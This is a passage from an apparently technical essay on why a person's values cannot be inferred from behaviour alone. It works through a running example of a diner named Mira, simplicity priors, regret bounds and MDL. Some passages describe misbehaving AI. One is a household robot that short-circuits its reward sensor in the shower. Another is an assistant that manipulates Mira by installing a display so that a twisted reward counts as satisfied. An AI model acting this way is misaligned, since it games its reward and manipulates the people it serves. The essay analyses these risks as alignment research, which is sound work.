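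These replies cover particular measures, and there are many other ways to penalise complexity. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every complexity penalty that machine learning researchers use. Shah thinks the proof suggests that those methods would fail too.

### How far the premises stretch

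The real Mira takes salad 90% of the time when she orders ahead, so her policy is not deterministic. Armstrong and Mindermann say that they chose deterministic policies for convenience, and that a pseudo-random policy can imitate a random one in their setting. For example, the state could include the date, and her policy could feed the date into a pseudo-random number generator. The state can also include the full history, so the setting covers people whose choices depend on their past.

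The argument also works with true randomness. The indifferent planner can return probabilities as easily as fixed actions, and negation cancels as before. Only self-copying needs to change, because a greedy planner never produces a 90% rate. The Boltzmann-rational planner with logarithmic rewards can replace it, provided Mira never rules out an option entirely. Those rewards went as low as −2.30, outside the permitted range, but dividing them by 2.31 and setting β to 2.31 brings them inside it without changing her choice probabilities. These changes lengthen the conversions a little, so c increases slightly.

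A more substantial premise is that a planner is a function defined for every reward. Mira has only one reward function, so her behaviour tests the planner at a single point. The habit account implies that she would order the same lunches even if she hated salad or cared only about cake. Most people would find this hard to believe, but the policy describes only what the actual Mira does, so it can't show what she would do with other values.

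The canteen can't find out by paying her to take salad, because payment only creates a new situation, and the habit table already has a line for it. If she responds to payment in a regular way, a short program can generate the lines that cover it, and the habit account can use the same program.

The sign-flipped pair also requires that −R be a permitted reward whenever R is. This holds when rewards can range from −1 to 1. An observer who allowed only rewards between 0 and 1 would exclude −R but not 1 − R, which reverses the order of the outcomes just as −R does.

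The premise that matters most is that any planner is possible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that partial restrictions on the planner give partial results for a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret eventually falls to zero, the observer can generally learn only the preferred action in each state from the person's behaviour. If the observer assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, the error in the estimated reward has a guaranteed bound that depends on how often the person visits each state. Either assumption would exclude most of the pairs in the Mira table, but it would also exclude temptation.

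### Half of the worst possible loss

How much could an assistant lose by acting on the wrong pair? Suppose it knows nothing about a person's reward function except that it lies between −1 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann state that, whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R),

where Reg(π, R) is the regret of π when R is the true reward. So for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret that is possible at all.

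For any reward R, let M be the value of the best policy, m the value of the worst, and V the value of the assistant's policy. The assistant's regret is M − V. If the true reward is instead −R, every value changes sign, so the best policy is worth −m, the assistant's is worth −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. If R is the reward with the largest gap between M and m, the assistant's regret under either R or −R is therefore at least half that gap.

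Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proves it for a different problem, where a machine learns from a reward signal that may be wrong in some states. For instance, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the signal can be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether the reading in the shower is false or the readings everywhere else are. The proof pairs each true reward R with 1 − R and reverses the error in the signal, so that the robot gets the same readings in both cases. In Mira's case, the planner takes the place of the faulty sensor because it stands between her values and what the observer sees.

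Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising, since a signal that can be wrong in any possible way has no real connection to the true reward. They use it as a reason to specify how the two are related.

Tossing a coin can achieve the minimum. With the earlier numbers for Mira, an assistant that always serves salad loses 15.95 per lunch if reversal is true. One that tosses a coin loses 7.98 on average under either temptation or reversal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, each of which might be the only valuable one. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between them, which loses exactly half of the attainable value.

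*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same records of a person's past but in which different actions are best. Any procedure that relies only on those records chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its probability of choosing correctly in one world and its probability of choosing correctly in the other therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

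Both results concern the worst case, and neither assigns probabilities to the possible rewards or worlds. An observer with good reason to think reversal unlikely could accept both results and still serve salad. The simplicity results matter more than the regret bound because a prior is the usual way to avoid a worst-case conclusion. Propositions 7 and 8 show that a simplicity prior can do little to separate the intended pair from its rivals.

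### When a loss is also a harm

Regret compares an assistant with a perfect one, so it can be large even when the assistant has made things better. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore compares the outcome with the *baseline value*, which is what would have happened without any assistant. For Mira, the baseline is choosing her own lunch. The table shows how the coin toss performs by this standard for the original Mira, who sometimes varies her choices.

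| True explanation and situation | Average loss when Mira chooses | Average loss with the coin | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation, ordering ahead | 1.6 | 8.0 | Worse by 6.4 |
| Temptation, at the counter | 12.8 | 8.0 | Better by 4.8 |
| Reversal, ordering ahead | 14.4 | 8.0 | Better by 6.4 |
| Reversal, at the counter | 3.2 | 8.0 | Worse by 4.8 |

The regret is the same in every row, but the assistant helps in two cases and harms in the other two.

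To measure how serious a harm is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the *orthogonal value*. This is the value a person can expect from a course of events that is unrelated to what they want and has the shortest possible description. An outcome with value V is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value,

where η runs from 0 to 1. They illustrate it with the building game Minecraft. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy a city that a player had spent years on. It would be very unlikely, however, to produce a city that the player detested, such as one made of giant spiders for a player who fears them. Only an agent that was trying to displease the player would build that.

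By this standard, the incorrect pairs carry different risks. An assistant that optimises the reversed reward behaves exactly like a malicious one. The habit account's zero reward makes every action equally good, so it gives the assistant no reason either to do great damage or to avoid it. Self-copying is the safest for choosing lunches, because the assistant serves what Mira would have taken anyway. But R_π gives her the maximum reward in every situation as long as she follows her policy, so an assistant that could also control her situation would have no reason to keep her away from the counter.

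The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, an assistant *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret. Suppose the assistant can install a display that Mira spends the day watching. If her original reward still applies, the display has overridden it. A twisted reward could instead agree with the original until the display comes on, then give her the maximum for watching it. Both rewards fit everything she does, with and without the display, but under the twisted reward she has no regret, so installing the display doesn't count as manipulation.

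Giving the twisted reward even a small probability can be dangerous. Suppose Mira gets 0.2 a day without the display under either reward. With the display, she gets 0.195 under the original reward and 1 under the twisted one. If the assistant gives the twisted reward a probability of 1%, it expects the display to be worth 0.99 × 0.195 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.203 a day. This is more than 0.2, so the assistant installs the display. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be a common problem, because the assistant can search all the ways of influencing a person for one that makes some reward very easy to satisfy.

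### If the values are only slightly wrong

A simplicity prior might avoid an error as extreme as reversal and find values close to the right ones, but these may still not be good enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a powerful agent optimises a *proxy*, a value function that passes some test of similarity to human values. It calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it hard enough always leads to the outcome that people value least.

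In their simplest model, each of a finite list of outcomes has a value from 0 to 1, and the proxy may be wrong about a limited fraction of them. If people consider no outcome perfect and don't value all outcomes equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test even if it may be wrong about only one outcome. Their example is a railway junction whose two switches have four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. Maximising a proxy that values the other three correctly but gives the collision a value of 1 will cause a collision.

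In a second model, where outcomes form a continuous range, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test, because the proxy can copy human values almost everywhere and add a thin spike at the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy isn't very natural, and that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely.

Their third model covers a more familiar mistake, in which the proxy includes everything that people value but trades these things off at different rates. Suppose Mira values taste and health, and an assistant values both but cares much more about taste. It will still choose a lunch that nothing else on the menu beats on both counts, but among those lunches it might pick the one she likes least. If every unbeaten lunch is fairly good by her standards, the assistant's choice will be too.

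*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* has a more encouraging result: a low enough expected error in a learned reward function guarantees low worst-case regret. However, an error that looks small on the original data can still lead to large regret, mainly because optimising the reward takes the agent into situations that were rare in those data.

All of these results measure the distance between the learned values and the true ones. In Mira's case the observer can't measure that distance, because temptation and reversal fit her lunches equally well and are as far apart as two sets of values can be. The work on proxies therefore describes a further risk, which an observer would face even after finding roughly the right values. Cross and colleagues consider using a simplicity prior to calculate how probable a catastrophic proxy is, but they don't do so because the answer could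 be almost any number, depending on the programming language.

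## Whether the intended explanation could be the shortest

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair that fits a person's behaviour, but it doesn't show which pair is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann went further in an early version of their paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), where they wrote that the simplest explanations are generally degenerate. This would follow if the intended pair were much longer than the shortest one, as they conjecture on informal grounds.

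Conjecture 9 states that, in a reasonable programming language, a "reasonable" pair is considerably longer than the shortest pair compatible with the person's policy. A reasonable pair is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. The term is not defined formally, because a formal definition would probably yield an algorithm for finding reasonable pairs, which would already solve the problem.

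### Three reasons to expect a long explanation

Human biases contain a lot of detail. Ariely and colleagues found in an experiment that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. This is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are more susceptible to it. A planner that treats anchoring as an error has to represent these differences numerically.

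An observer can extract these numbers from a pair by calculating the person's regret in every situation. The result is a *bias function*, which records how large the person's mistakes are and where they occur. Under the temptation account, for example, Mira's mistakes are far larger at the counter than when she orders ahead. The degenerate pairs have trivial bias functions. Habit and greedy self-copying give zero everywhere, and negated self-copying gives a loss of 1 at every step.

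Judgements about rationality also vary, so a pair has to encode one set of judgements out of many. Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a pair contains information about whoever judged it reasonable, including their culture, their personality and how the question was put to them. The observed person's policy doesn't supply that information.

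Finally, nobody has found a simple way to derive values from behaviour, despite a long search. Philosophers have proposed methods such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider all these methods underdefined and disputed. Revealed preference is more explicit, but an economist who takes it too far will conclude that anyone who misses an achievable goal didn't want it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this history as indicative, not as a proof.

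### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of this argument, gave the name *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis* to the opposite possibility, that the intended pair happens to be the shortest way to generate the person's policy. He doesn't believe it, but argues that the three reasons above do little to rule it out.

The hypothesis is consistent with Proposition 7. The habit pair contains a program that generates Mira's lunches, and the shortest such program might work by calculating what someone who values salad and discounts delayed rewards would do. The habit pair would then consist of the temptation account plus a few instructions for copying its output, so an observer who tried programs in order of length would reach the temptation account before the habit pair.

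Kokotajlo responds to the argument from detail that only relative length matters. A human brain is a large and messy network that deals with a huge variety of situations, so any program that reproduces its behaviour will be long. Showing that the intended pair is long doesn't show that something else is shorter.

The argument from varying judgements has a different problem, because an explanation can contain more information than the facts it explains without being more complex. For example, the rule "multiply each number by itself" generates a list of the first thousand square numbers, and it also gives the next square, which the list does not. Yet the rule isn't more complex than the list, since the list's Kolmogorov complexity is roughly the length of the rule. Every program that generates a policy, including the shortest, contains some information that the policy lacks, if only about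 which program it is.

The search for a theory of human values has failed, but physicists haven't found a complete theory of the universe either. They don't test every possible program in order of length, so their difficulties are weak evidence about whether the true theory is the shortest one that fits, and the same could be true of human values.

### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo extends the comparison with physics to argue that Armstrong and Mindermann have proved too much. Suppose a physicist wants to explain the whole history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This problem has degenerate solutions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the laws a list of everything that happens, or the initial conditions could be E itself and the laws could do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest solution, because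 each can contain the shortest solution and use it to generate E. If this made simplicity useless for finding values, it should also make it useless for finding the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept on these grounds.

One reply is that physicists mostly want predictions, and a degenerate solution predicts as well as any other. Predicting the universe corresponds to predicting Mira's lunches, and nobody disputes that an observer can learn to do that. Unlimited data and computing power would let the physicist finish, but the observer would still have to divide Mira's policy into a planner and a reward.

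But physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and the answer depends on how they divide laws from initial conditions. Suppose someone asks whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the laws just list the actual history, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so everything would have gone on as before. A good predictor might avoid this problem without separating laws from conditions, by adding the posting to the record so far and predicting what comes next.

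A stronger reply is that the laws of physics apply at every moment, so the universe's history shows what they do with many different inputs, whereas Mira's lunches show what her planner does with only one reward function. People, unlike planets, comment on their own mistakes, but those comments are more behaviour to interpret. The analogy with physics shows that near-minimal degenerate solutions aren't enough to discredit simplicity in general, but it gives no reason to expect the shortest program for a person to separate their values from their errors.

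### Does the bias function add length?

Armstrong's reply to Kokotajlo focuses on the bias function b. The intended pair yields both the policy and a detailed b, whereas a degenerate pair yields the policy and a b with almost no detail. The intended pair must therefore have a longer description, unless b can be worked out from the policy.

In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, up to a small constant,

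K(p, R) ≥ K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b|π*),

where π* is the shortest program for the policy π, and K(b|π*) is the number of extra bits needed to produce the bias function from that program. If this last term is large, the intended pair is far from the minimum and Conjecture 9 is true.

Kokotajlo objects that assuming a large last term begs the question. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, π* already contains the intended planner and reward, and a few instructions can extract them and calculate the bias function. Armstrong accepts that this is possible but replies that nobody has found a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, which he counts as evidence against it. But the people who searched worked from samples of behaviour, while the formula starts from the shortest program that generates all of it. Nobody has ever had such a program for a human, so their failure is only weak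 evidence about how easy it would be to read biases from one.

The draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted for publication assumed the disputed inequality outright, in the form

K(π, b) > K(π) + 5C,

where C was the draft's counterpart to c. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft called this a strong assumption that they had not justified. The reviewer later found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

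*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* applies the same reasoning to an auction in which the best strategy is to bid what an item is worth to you. A bidder values one kind of chocolate at €40 and another at €30. Before each sale, the announcer mentions either 60, which raises the bid by €10, or 0, which lowers it by €10. The announcer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". Six pairs produce the same bids.

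| Biases | Other things the bidder enjoys | Preferred chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Naming a price near the announced number | Milk |
| Anchoring | None | Milk |
| Swayed by the words "sweet" and "sour" | Naming a price near the announced number | Dark |
| Anchoring, and swayed by the words | None | Dark |
| None | Naming a price near the announced number, and a pleasant description | Dark |
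| Anchoring | A pleasant description | Dark |

Picking one of the six from an unordered list takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, more bits than the bids supply. Ordering the list by length can reduce this number. If n programs generate the policy and are no longer than the intended one, counting the intended one itself, an observer who has the policy needs about log₂ n further bits to identify it. If the intended program is the shortest, then n = 1 and no further bits are needed. The extra information is therefore a problem for a simplicity prior only if another program is at least as short.

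*Toy model* also argues that further experiments won't help, because a fully rational bidder with unusual tastes will always be simpler than one with a realistic mix of biases. Suppose the bidder can choose which number the announcer mentions. A bidder who knows about anchoring might choose the price they already had in mind. To explain this without a bias, the observer has to give the bidder another taste, and the rational account starts to look contrived. *Toy model* attributes that impression to assumptions that human observers make without noticing, such as that people want money and spend it fairly efficiently. A language that already contained these assumptions might make the biased account shorter.

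By Proposition 7, a self-copying account is at most c bits longer than the intended one, even after a thousand experiments, but that doesn't mean it is shorter. *Toy model* relies on the earlier paper for the claim that full rationality is simpler, but that paper only conjectures it.

### How many explanations compete for first place

Another argument for Conjecture 9 depends on counting. Suppose N decompositions of a policy have about the same complexity as the intended one. If being intended is unrelated to being short, the chance that the intended decomposition is the shortest is about 1/N, and N is probably very large.

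Kokotajlo replies that many of these rivals are modified versions of the intended pair. An unnecessary modification makes a theory longer, so a search that starts with the shortest theories finds the original first. This reply is convincing for habit and self-copying if those explanations have to use the intended pair to generate the policy. It is less convincing for respectability, which is a separate theory of what Mira wants and could be shorter than temptation.

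Kokotajlo gives a similar example about charity. A person says they care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. An observer could accept that they care and add a separate excuse for each fact. A simpler explanation is that they want others, and themselves, to believe that they care. Accepting it means using something like Occam's razor to infer values, which would give the wrong answer if the person really does care but is confused or weak-willed.

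The shortest program for a person might also have no parts that correspond to a planner and a reward. Kokotajlo suspects that better theories of the brain will describe many components, and that people will debate which ones an assistant should serve and which it should try to improve on. The shortest compatible pair might then be that program treated as a habit table. The intended pair would need extra bits to specify the division into planner and reward, unless the program made that division easy to describe. This possibility seems a better reason to doubt the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis than the complexity of human biases alone.

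### A bounded advantage

Suppose the hypothesis is true after all. How strongly would a simplicity prior favour the intended pair H over a degenerate pair G? Both fit the policy exactly, so the data cancel and the odds are

2^(K(G) − K(H)).

H is the shortest pair, and by Proposition 7, G is at most c bits longer. The odds in favour of H are therefore between 1 and 2^c, and they stay the same no matter how many lunches the observer records.

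The right-hand column below gives the highest probability the observer could ever assign to H, counting only its four known rivals (the three degenerate pairs and the sign-flipped one) and assuming each is a full c bits longer than H.

| c | Highest odds for H over one rival | Highest probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 20 | About 1 million to 1 | 99.9996% |

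About 25 lunches gave, on average, 10 bits of evidence for treating Mira's two situations separately. If a result shows only that the rival explanations are within 10 bits of each other, we could still be nearly certain which is right.

If the hypothesis is false, the intended pair can be longer than G by any amount, so the odds against that pair have no such limit.

The choice of language can also reverse the odds, as it could for the sign-flipped pair. A translator between two general-purpose programming languages typically takes thousands of bits, so an explanation that is 10 bits shorter than its rival in one language may be 10 bits longer in the other.

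### Choosing the shortest pair or averaging over all of them

An assistant doesn't have to commit to one pair. It could average the rewards of all the compatible pairs, weighted by their probabilities. Let w_T, w_R, w_S and w_N be the probabilities of temptation, reversal, self-copying and negated self-copying. The average reward is

(w_T − w_R) R + (w_S − w_N) R_π,

where R is the reward in the temptation account and R_π is the reward for following Mira's policy. Habit contributes nothing because its reward is zero.

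If temptation and reversal were the only possibilities, the size of temptation's lead wouldn't matter. The average would be a positive multiple of R, so an assistant that was 51% sure of temptation would serve the same lunches as one that was certain. But if the language gave reversal the advantage, even by a fraction of a bit, the assistant would serve the worst lunches it could.

With self-copying included, take the predictable Mira, for whom salad is worth 1 and cake 0.6 under temptation. At the counter, the assistant serves salad if

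0.4 (w_T − w_R) > w_S − w_N.

The invented program lengths given earlier were 1,010 bits for habit, 1,022 for self-copying and 1,026 for its negation. If temptation takes 995 bits and reversal 999, the shortest pair and the average both recommend salad. If temptation takes 1,300 bits, the shortest pair is habit, which recommends nothing. The average then depends almost entirely on self-copying, which has 16 times the weight of its negation, so the assistant learns to imitate Mira, serving her cake at the counter and salad when she orders ahead. Lazzati and Metelli's centroid led to the same advice, though they averaged over rewards for a known planner.

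Averaging also weakens the argument from varying judgements. Suppose people would accept any of 1,000 versions of the temptation account, which differ in details such as how steeply Mira discounts, and that each version is 10 bits longer than the habit account. Each version is then about a thousand times less probable than the habit account, but together they are almost as probable. The bits needed to choose one version don't matter if every version recommends roughly the same lunches. But degenerate explanations also come in many versions, and nobody has worked out which group is larger.

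### Measuring the complexity of a choice rule

No one can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of a human policy, so the dispute has gone on without measurements. Economists have defined simpler measures that they can calculate, at least for idealised choosers.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider an observer who knows what someone would pick from every possible menu of N items, but nothing about what the items are. They measure complexity by the smallest number of rankings needed for every choice to be the best item on its menu according to at least one ranking. An ordinary rational chooser needs one ranking. No chooser needs more than N − 1, and as N grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need that many.

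In one example, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without. The explanation makes sense because frogs' legs may be a sign of a good kitchen. Here the shortest explanation is also the one most people would give.

The intended explanation isn't the shortest for someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The obvious explanation is that the person doesn't want to look greedy, but the method explains the choice using rankings that have nothing to do with this. It needs log₂ N rankings for N slices, rounded up, so eight slices require three. For a voter who always picks the median candidate from an odd-numbered list, the method needs between 40 and 91 rankings if there are 100 possible candidates, though it would be more natural to say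 that the voter is balancing two opposed considerations.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude. Part of the problem is its restricted format. In a general-purpose language, "take the second-largest" is a very short program, but it doesn't show whether the person is being polite, dislikes large slices, or wants the largest and keeps misjudging it. They also remark that an observer who knew the context would be sceptical of a ranking that minimised the person's evident well-being. The choices alone would give no reason for that scepticism.

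*Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) measures the work the chooser has to do. A simple machine reads a list of options one at a time, and the complexity of a rule is the smallest number of internal states the machine needs to follow it. Taking the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory, requires one state. Picking the best of n possible options requires n − 1 states, because the machine has to keep track of the best option so far. Choosing the best of 100 possible flights therefore requires 99 states.

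Salant proves that any rule simpler than utility maximisation is sensitive to the order of the options. Real choosers show this sensitivity too. In 1981 American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time. Salant also works out the best rules for someone who wants good outcomes but has few states. These rules favour options near the beginning of a list, and sometimes the last one, and can produce a bias towards a default option.

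This somewhat supports the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis because it shows that a single limit on memory can generate several biases, so a planner doesn't always need a separate entry for each. Armstrong and Mindermann mention related work that treats biases as sensible uses of limited computing power, but they knew of no practical algorithms for it. Such theories would still have to explain why anchoring is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

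The number of states isn't a description length, though. A program that remembers the best option so far takes only a few lines, however many states the machine needs to run it. The measure also applies to the rule, not to the reasons for following it. A travel agent who books the first satisfactory flight needs one state, whether the agent wants a good flight and is saving effort, likes booking the first satisfactory one, or wants a terrible flight but is very bad at finding one.

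## Description languages, wrong model classes and the universal prior

The length of an explanation depends on the language in which the observer writes it. The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity against this objection is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant T such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ T for every x,

where T is roughly the length of the longer of the two translators between them.

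### A constant that data never outweigh

Sterkenburg points out that the theorem gives less reassurance about a single object than about a growing sequence. If we fix two computers, T becomes negligible relative to the length of the sequence as the sequence grows. But if we fix the object first and then choose the computers, the difference in complexity can be arbitrarily large. Mira's values are a single object, since the planner and reward that explain her record stay the same size even as the record grows with every lunch.

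When two explanations make different predictions, observing more lunches can make up for a bad choice of description language. Suppose a change of language lengthens the two-situation explanation by 2,000 bits relative to the single preference. The two-situation explanation gains 0.397 bits per lunch, so it catches up after about 5,000 lunches, or some 20 years of office work. Temptation and reversal make the same predictions about every lunch, so more lunches can't change whatever lead the language gives to one of them.

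A small change to any programming language can make the lead very large. Suppose the one-bit program 0 now outputs the reversal pair, while a program that begins with 1 runs its remaining bits as before. The new language is still universal, and every other explanation becomes at most one bit longer. If temptation took 995 bits before, it now takes 996, and the observer favours reversal by 2^995 to 1. This observer would also predict Mira's lunches very well from the first day, because half of the prior is already on her exact policy. Good predictions therefore don't show that the language is good for finding values.

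Armstrong and Mindermann require a language to be c-reasonable, which excludes this one but still allows the many languages in which reversal is only a few bits shorter.

### The search for a natural language

In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a computer that everyone ought to use by letting computers emulate each other at random. A universal computer that receives random bits will sometimes start to emulate a second computer, which may go on to emulate a third. Contrived computers should be hard to emulate by accident. If the process settled down, the share of time it spent at each computer would give that computer a weight that nobody had to choose. Müller proved that no such stable set of weights exists over all computers.

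The choice of computer can matter even more to an agent than to an observer. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in 2015 for an idealised agent that plans using a universal mixture of possible environments. For almost any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes the agent follow it, provided the agent expects the policy to bring some reward. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment in which any departure from the policy permanently ends all reward. The agent never departs, so it never discovers the mistake. An assistant with a prior like this might serve Mira cake every day because it believes that serving her salad even once would do her severe and permanent harm.

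Passive observers are better off in theory, because their universal mixtures converge on the true probabilities if some computable process generates the data. But Sterkenburg cites Neth's objection that the approximations people can compute need not converge on the same predictions.

A different proposal is to start from human psychology. People usually have little trouble working out what others want, so a language with short words for wanting, regretting and giving in might make temptation the shortest explanation of Mira's behaviour. But someone has to define those words precisely enough for a computer to use. That includes deciding which choices count as giving in, which is the problem the simplicity prior was supposed to solve.

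Describing many people together might help, because the definitions would have to be written only once. Suppose a theory of human motives takes 100,000 bits and shortens the description of each person by 50 bits. With more than 2,000 people, including the theory makes the total description shorter, so an observer looking for the shortest joint description of a larger town might find the theory without being given it. This seems to me the best case for the proposal, but the town's behaviour has degenerate explanations too.

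A program can reverse everybody's values at once with the same two minus signs that reverse Mira's, and another program can use the theory of motives to generate the entries in a habit table for the town.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) describes a related proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues, who measure the length of a program that has access to all the information available beforehand. For Mira, that information could include novels, diaries and psychology textbooks. A program could then refer to a chapter on self-control, which would make temptation much shorter to describe. The choice of language would also matter less, since programs could take much of their content from these texts. But a program can also use the same chapter and negate the result, and the texts include cynical accounts of human motives alongside generous ones.

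### Whether neural networks supply one

Neural networks already predict human behaviour, and nobody designed them around a theory of values, so they might provide a less arbitrary measure of simplicity. Training usually includes *weight decay*, which pushes the network's weights towards zero. Musat studies networks that apply the same layer in a loop, have unlimited working memory, and store each weight as a multiple of a small step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For a function f, the smallest possible weights satisfy

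min ‖θ‖ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Here θ ranges over the weights of all such networks that compute f, and ‖θ‖ᵖ is the sum of the absolute weights, each raised to the power p, where p ≥ 1. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof works in both directions. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left-hand side. A program can describe a network with N non-zero weights in about N log₂ N bits, most of which record where those weights are. A network with few non-zero weights therefore can't compute a very complex function. Conversely, the positions of the non-zero weights in a large grid can store a program, and a comparatively small circuit can read the grid and run the program. By this formula, a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

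The theorem holds for every choice of universal computer, because T vanishes in the ratio, so it gives no grounds for preferring one computer over another. It is also too coarse to separate Mira's explanations. If temptation takes 995 bits and reversal 999, the formula gives 99.9 and 100.3, which differ by less than half a weight, and the theorem allows errors far larger than that.

A more basic obstacle is that a network predicting Mira's lunches computes her policy, so weight decay only favours some policies over others. To obtain her values, a designer would still have to divide the network into a planner and a reward. Small additional circuits could then turn the intended division into a habit table or a reversal, just as short additions to a program can.

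Musat's result also applies only to the smallest possible weights, which training may not find. Networks with random weights don't seem to behave like random programs. As looped networks with independently drawn weights grow larger, either almost none have small weights overall, or almost none ever produce output.

The evidence is more favourable for ordinary networks without loops. Sterkenburg discusses experiments in which Mingard and colleagues gave networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its length under a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but doubts that the networks can therefore stand in for the universal prior, since every predictor favours short descriptions in some code. It is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit the networks' particular bias. Researchers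 can answer that for lunches by checking predictions, but they have no such check for values.

### When every candidate is wrong

So far, the true explanation of Mira's behaviour has usually been one of the candidates. If it isn't, MDL can fail even at prediction.

Suppose Mira takes cake on half of all days, and a rule based on how well she slept predicts her choice 80% of the time. The observer also has an endless list of other rules, each based on a different detail of the day. On 30% of days, the easy ones, every rule on the list is right. On the remaining hard days, each rule is equally likely to be right or wrong, independently of the others. Each rule on the list is therefore wrong 35% of the time, compared with 20% for the sleep rule, which is the best.

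About 7,000 of the first 10,000 lunches fall on hard days. The chance that a given rule gets all of those days right is one in 2^7,000, but the list is endless, so a rule with a perfect record probably appears within roughly the first 2^7,000 entries. Stating its position takes slightly more than 7,000 bits, and recording the lunches then takes no more. The sleep rule is short, but recording its mistakes takes about 7,220 bits. MDL therefore selects the rule with the perfect record, which will be wrong about 35% of the time on future lunches. With more data, MDL selects a different rule from the list that predicts no better.

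This example adapts Grünwald and Langford's construction in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. They prove that the excess error can come close to 16 percentage points and that no amount of data removes it. A Bayesian observer who averages over the rules does no better. The result requires a code that gives fairly short codewords to rules far down the list. In this example, doubling the number of bits used to state a position would be enough to keep the sleep rule from being rejected.

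The failure comes from assuming that each rule is equally likely to be wrong on every day. The observer makes this assumption to calculate how many bits the lunches take, but the rules on the list are never wrong on easy days. As Grünwald and Roos explain, the no-hypercompression inequality limits the chance that a rival distribution will fit the data better than the true one by luck. That limit need not hold for the sleep rule, which is only the best of several wrong distributions.

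Grünwald and Langford show that an observer can avoid the problem by using description length to limit future errors. A common bound on a rule's future error rate, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

error rate so far + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where L is the length of the rule in bits and m is the number of lunches. With 99% confidence, the rule with the perfect record gets a bound of 49%, because it is so long. A ten-bit sleep rule gets 22%, so the observer chooses it.

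The problem also occurs in less contrived settings. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen studied linear regression with models that assumed the noise was equally large for every data point, when in fact it varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more terms. Grünwald and Roos add that MDL eventually chooses the best model from a finite list, but it may choose very bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. They also cite de Heide, who found the problem in some real data sets.

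Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less influence. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*, so that the posterior is proportional to

P(H) × P(D|H)^η.

The observer minimises the weighted description length L(H) + η L(D|H). With η = ½, the sleep rule's total falls to about 3,610 bits, while no rule on the list gets below about 4,470. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't learn η from the data, so Grünwald and van Ommen developed a separate method, SafeBayes, which tends to choose a small η when the posterior doesn't concentrate.

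A lower learning rate can restore good predictions, but it does not affect the choice between temptation and reversal, because equal likelihoods remain equal when raised to the same power.

### Small mistakes about how Mira decides

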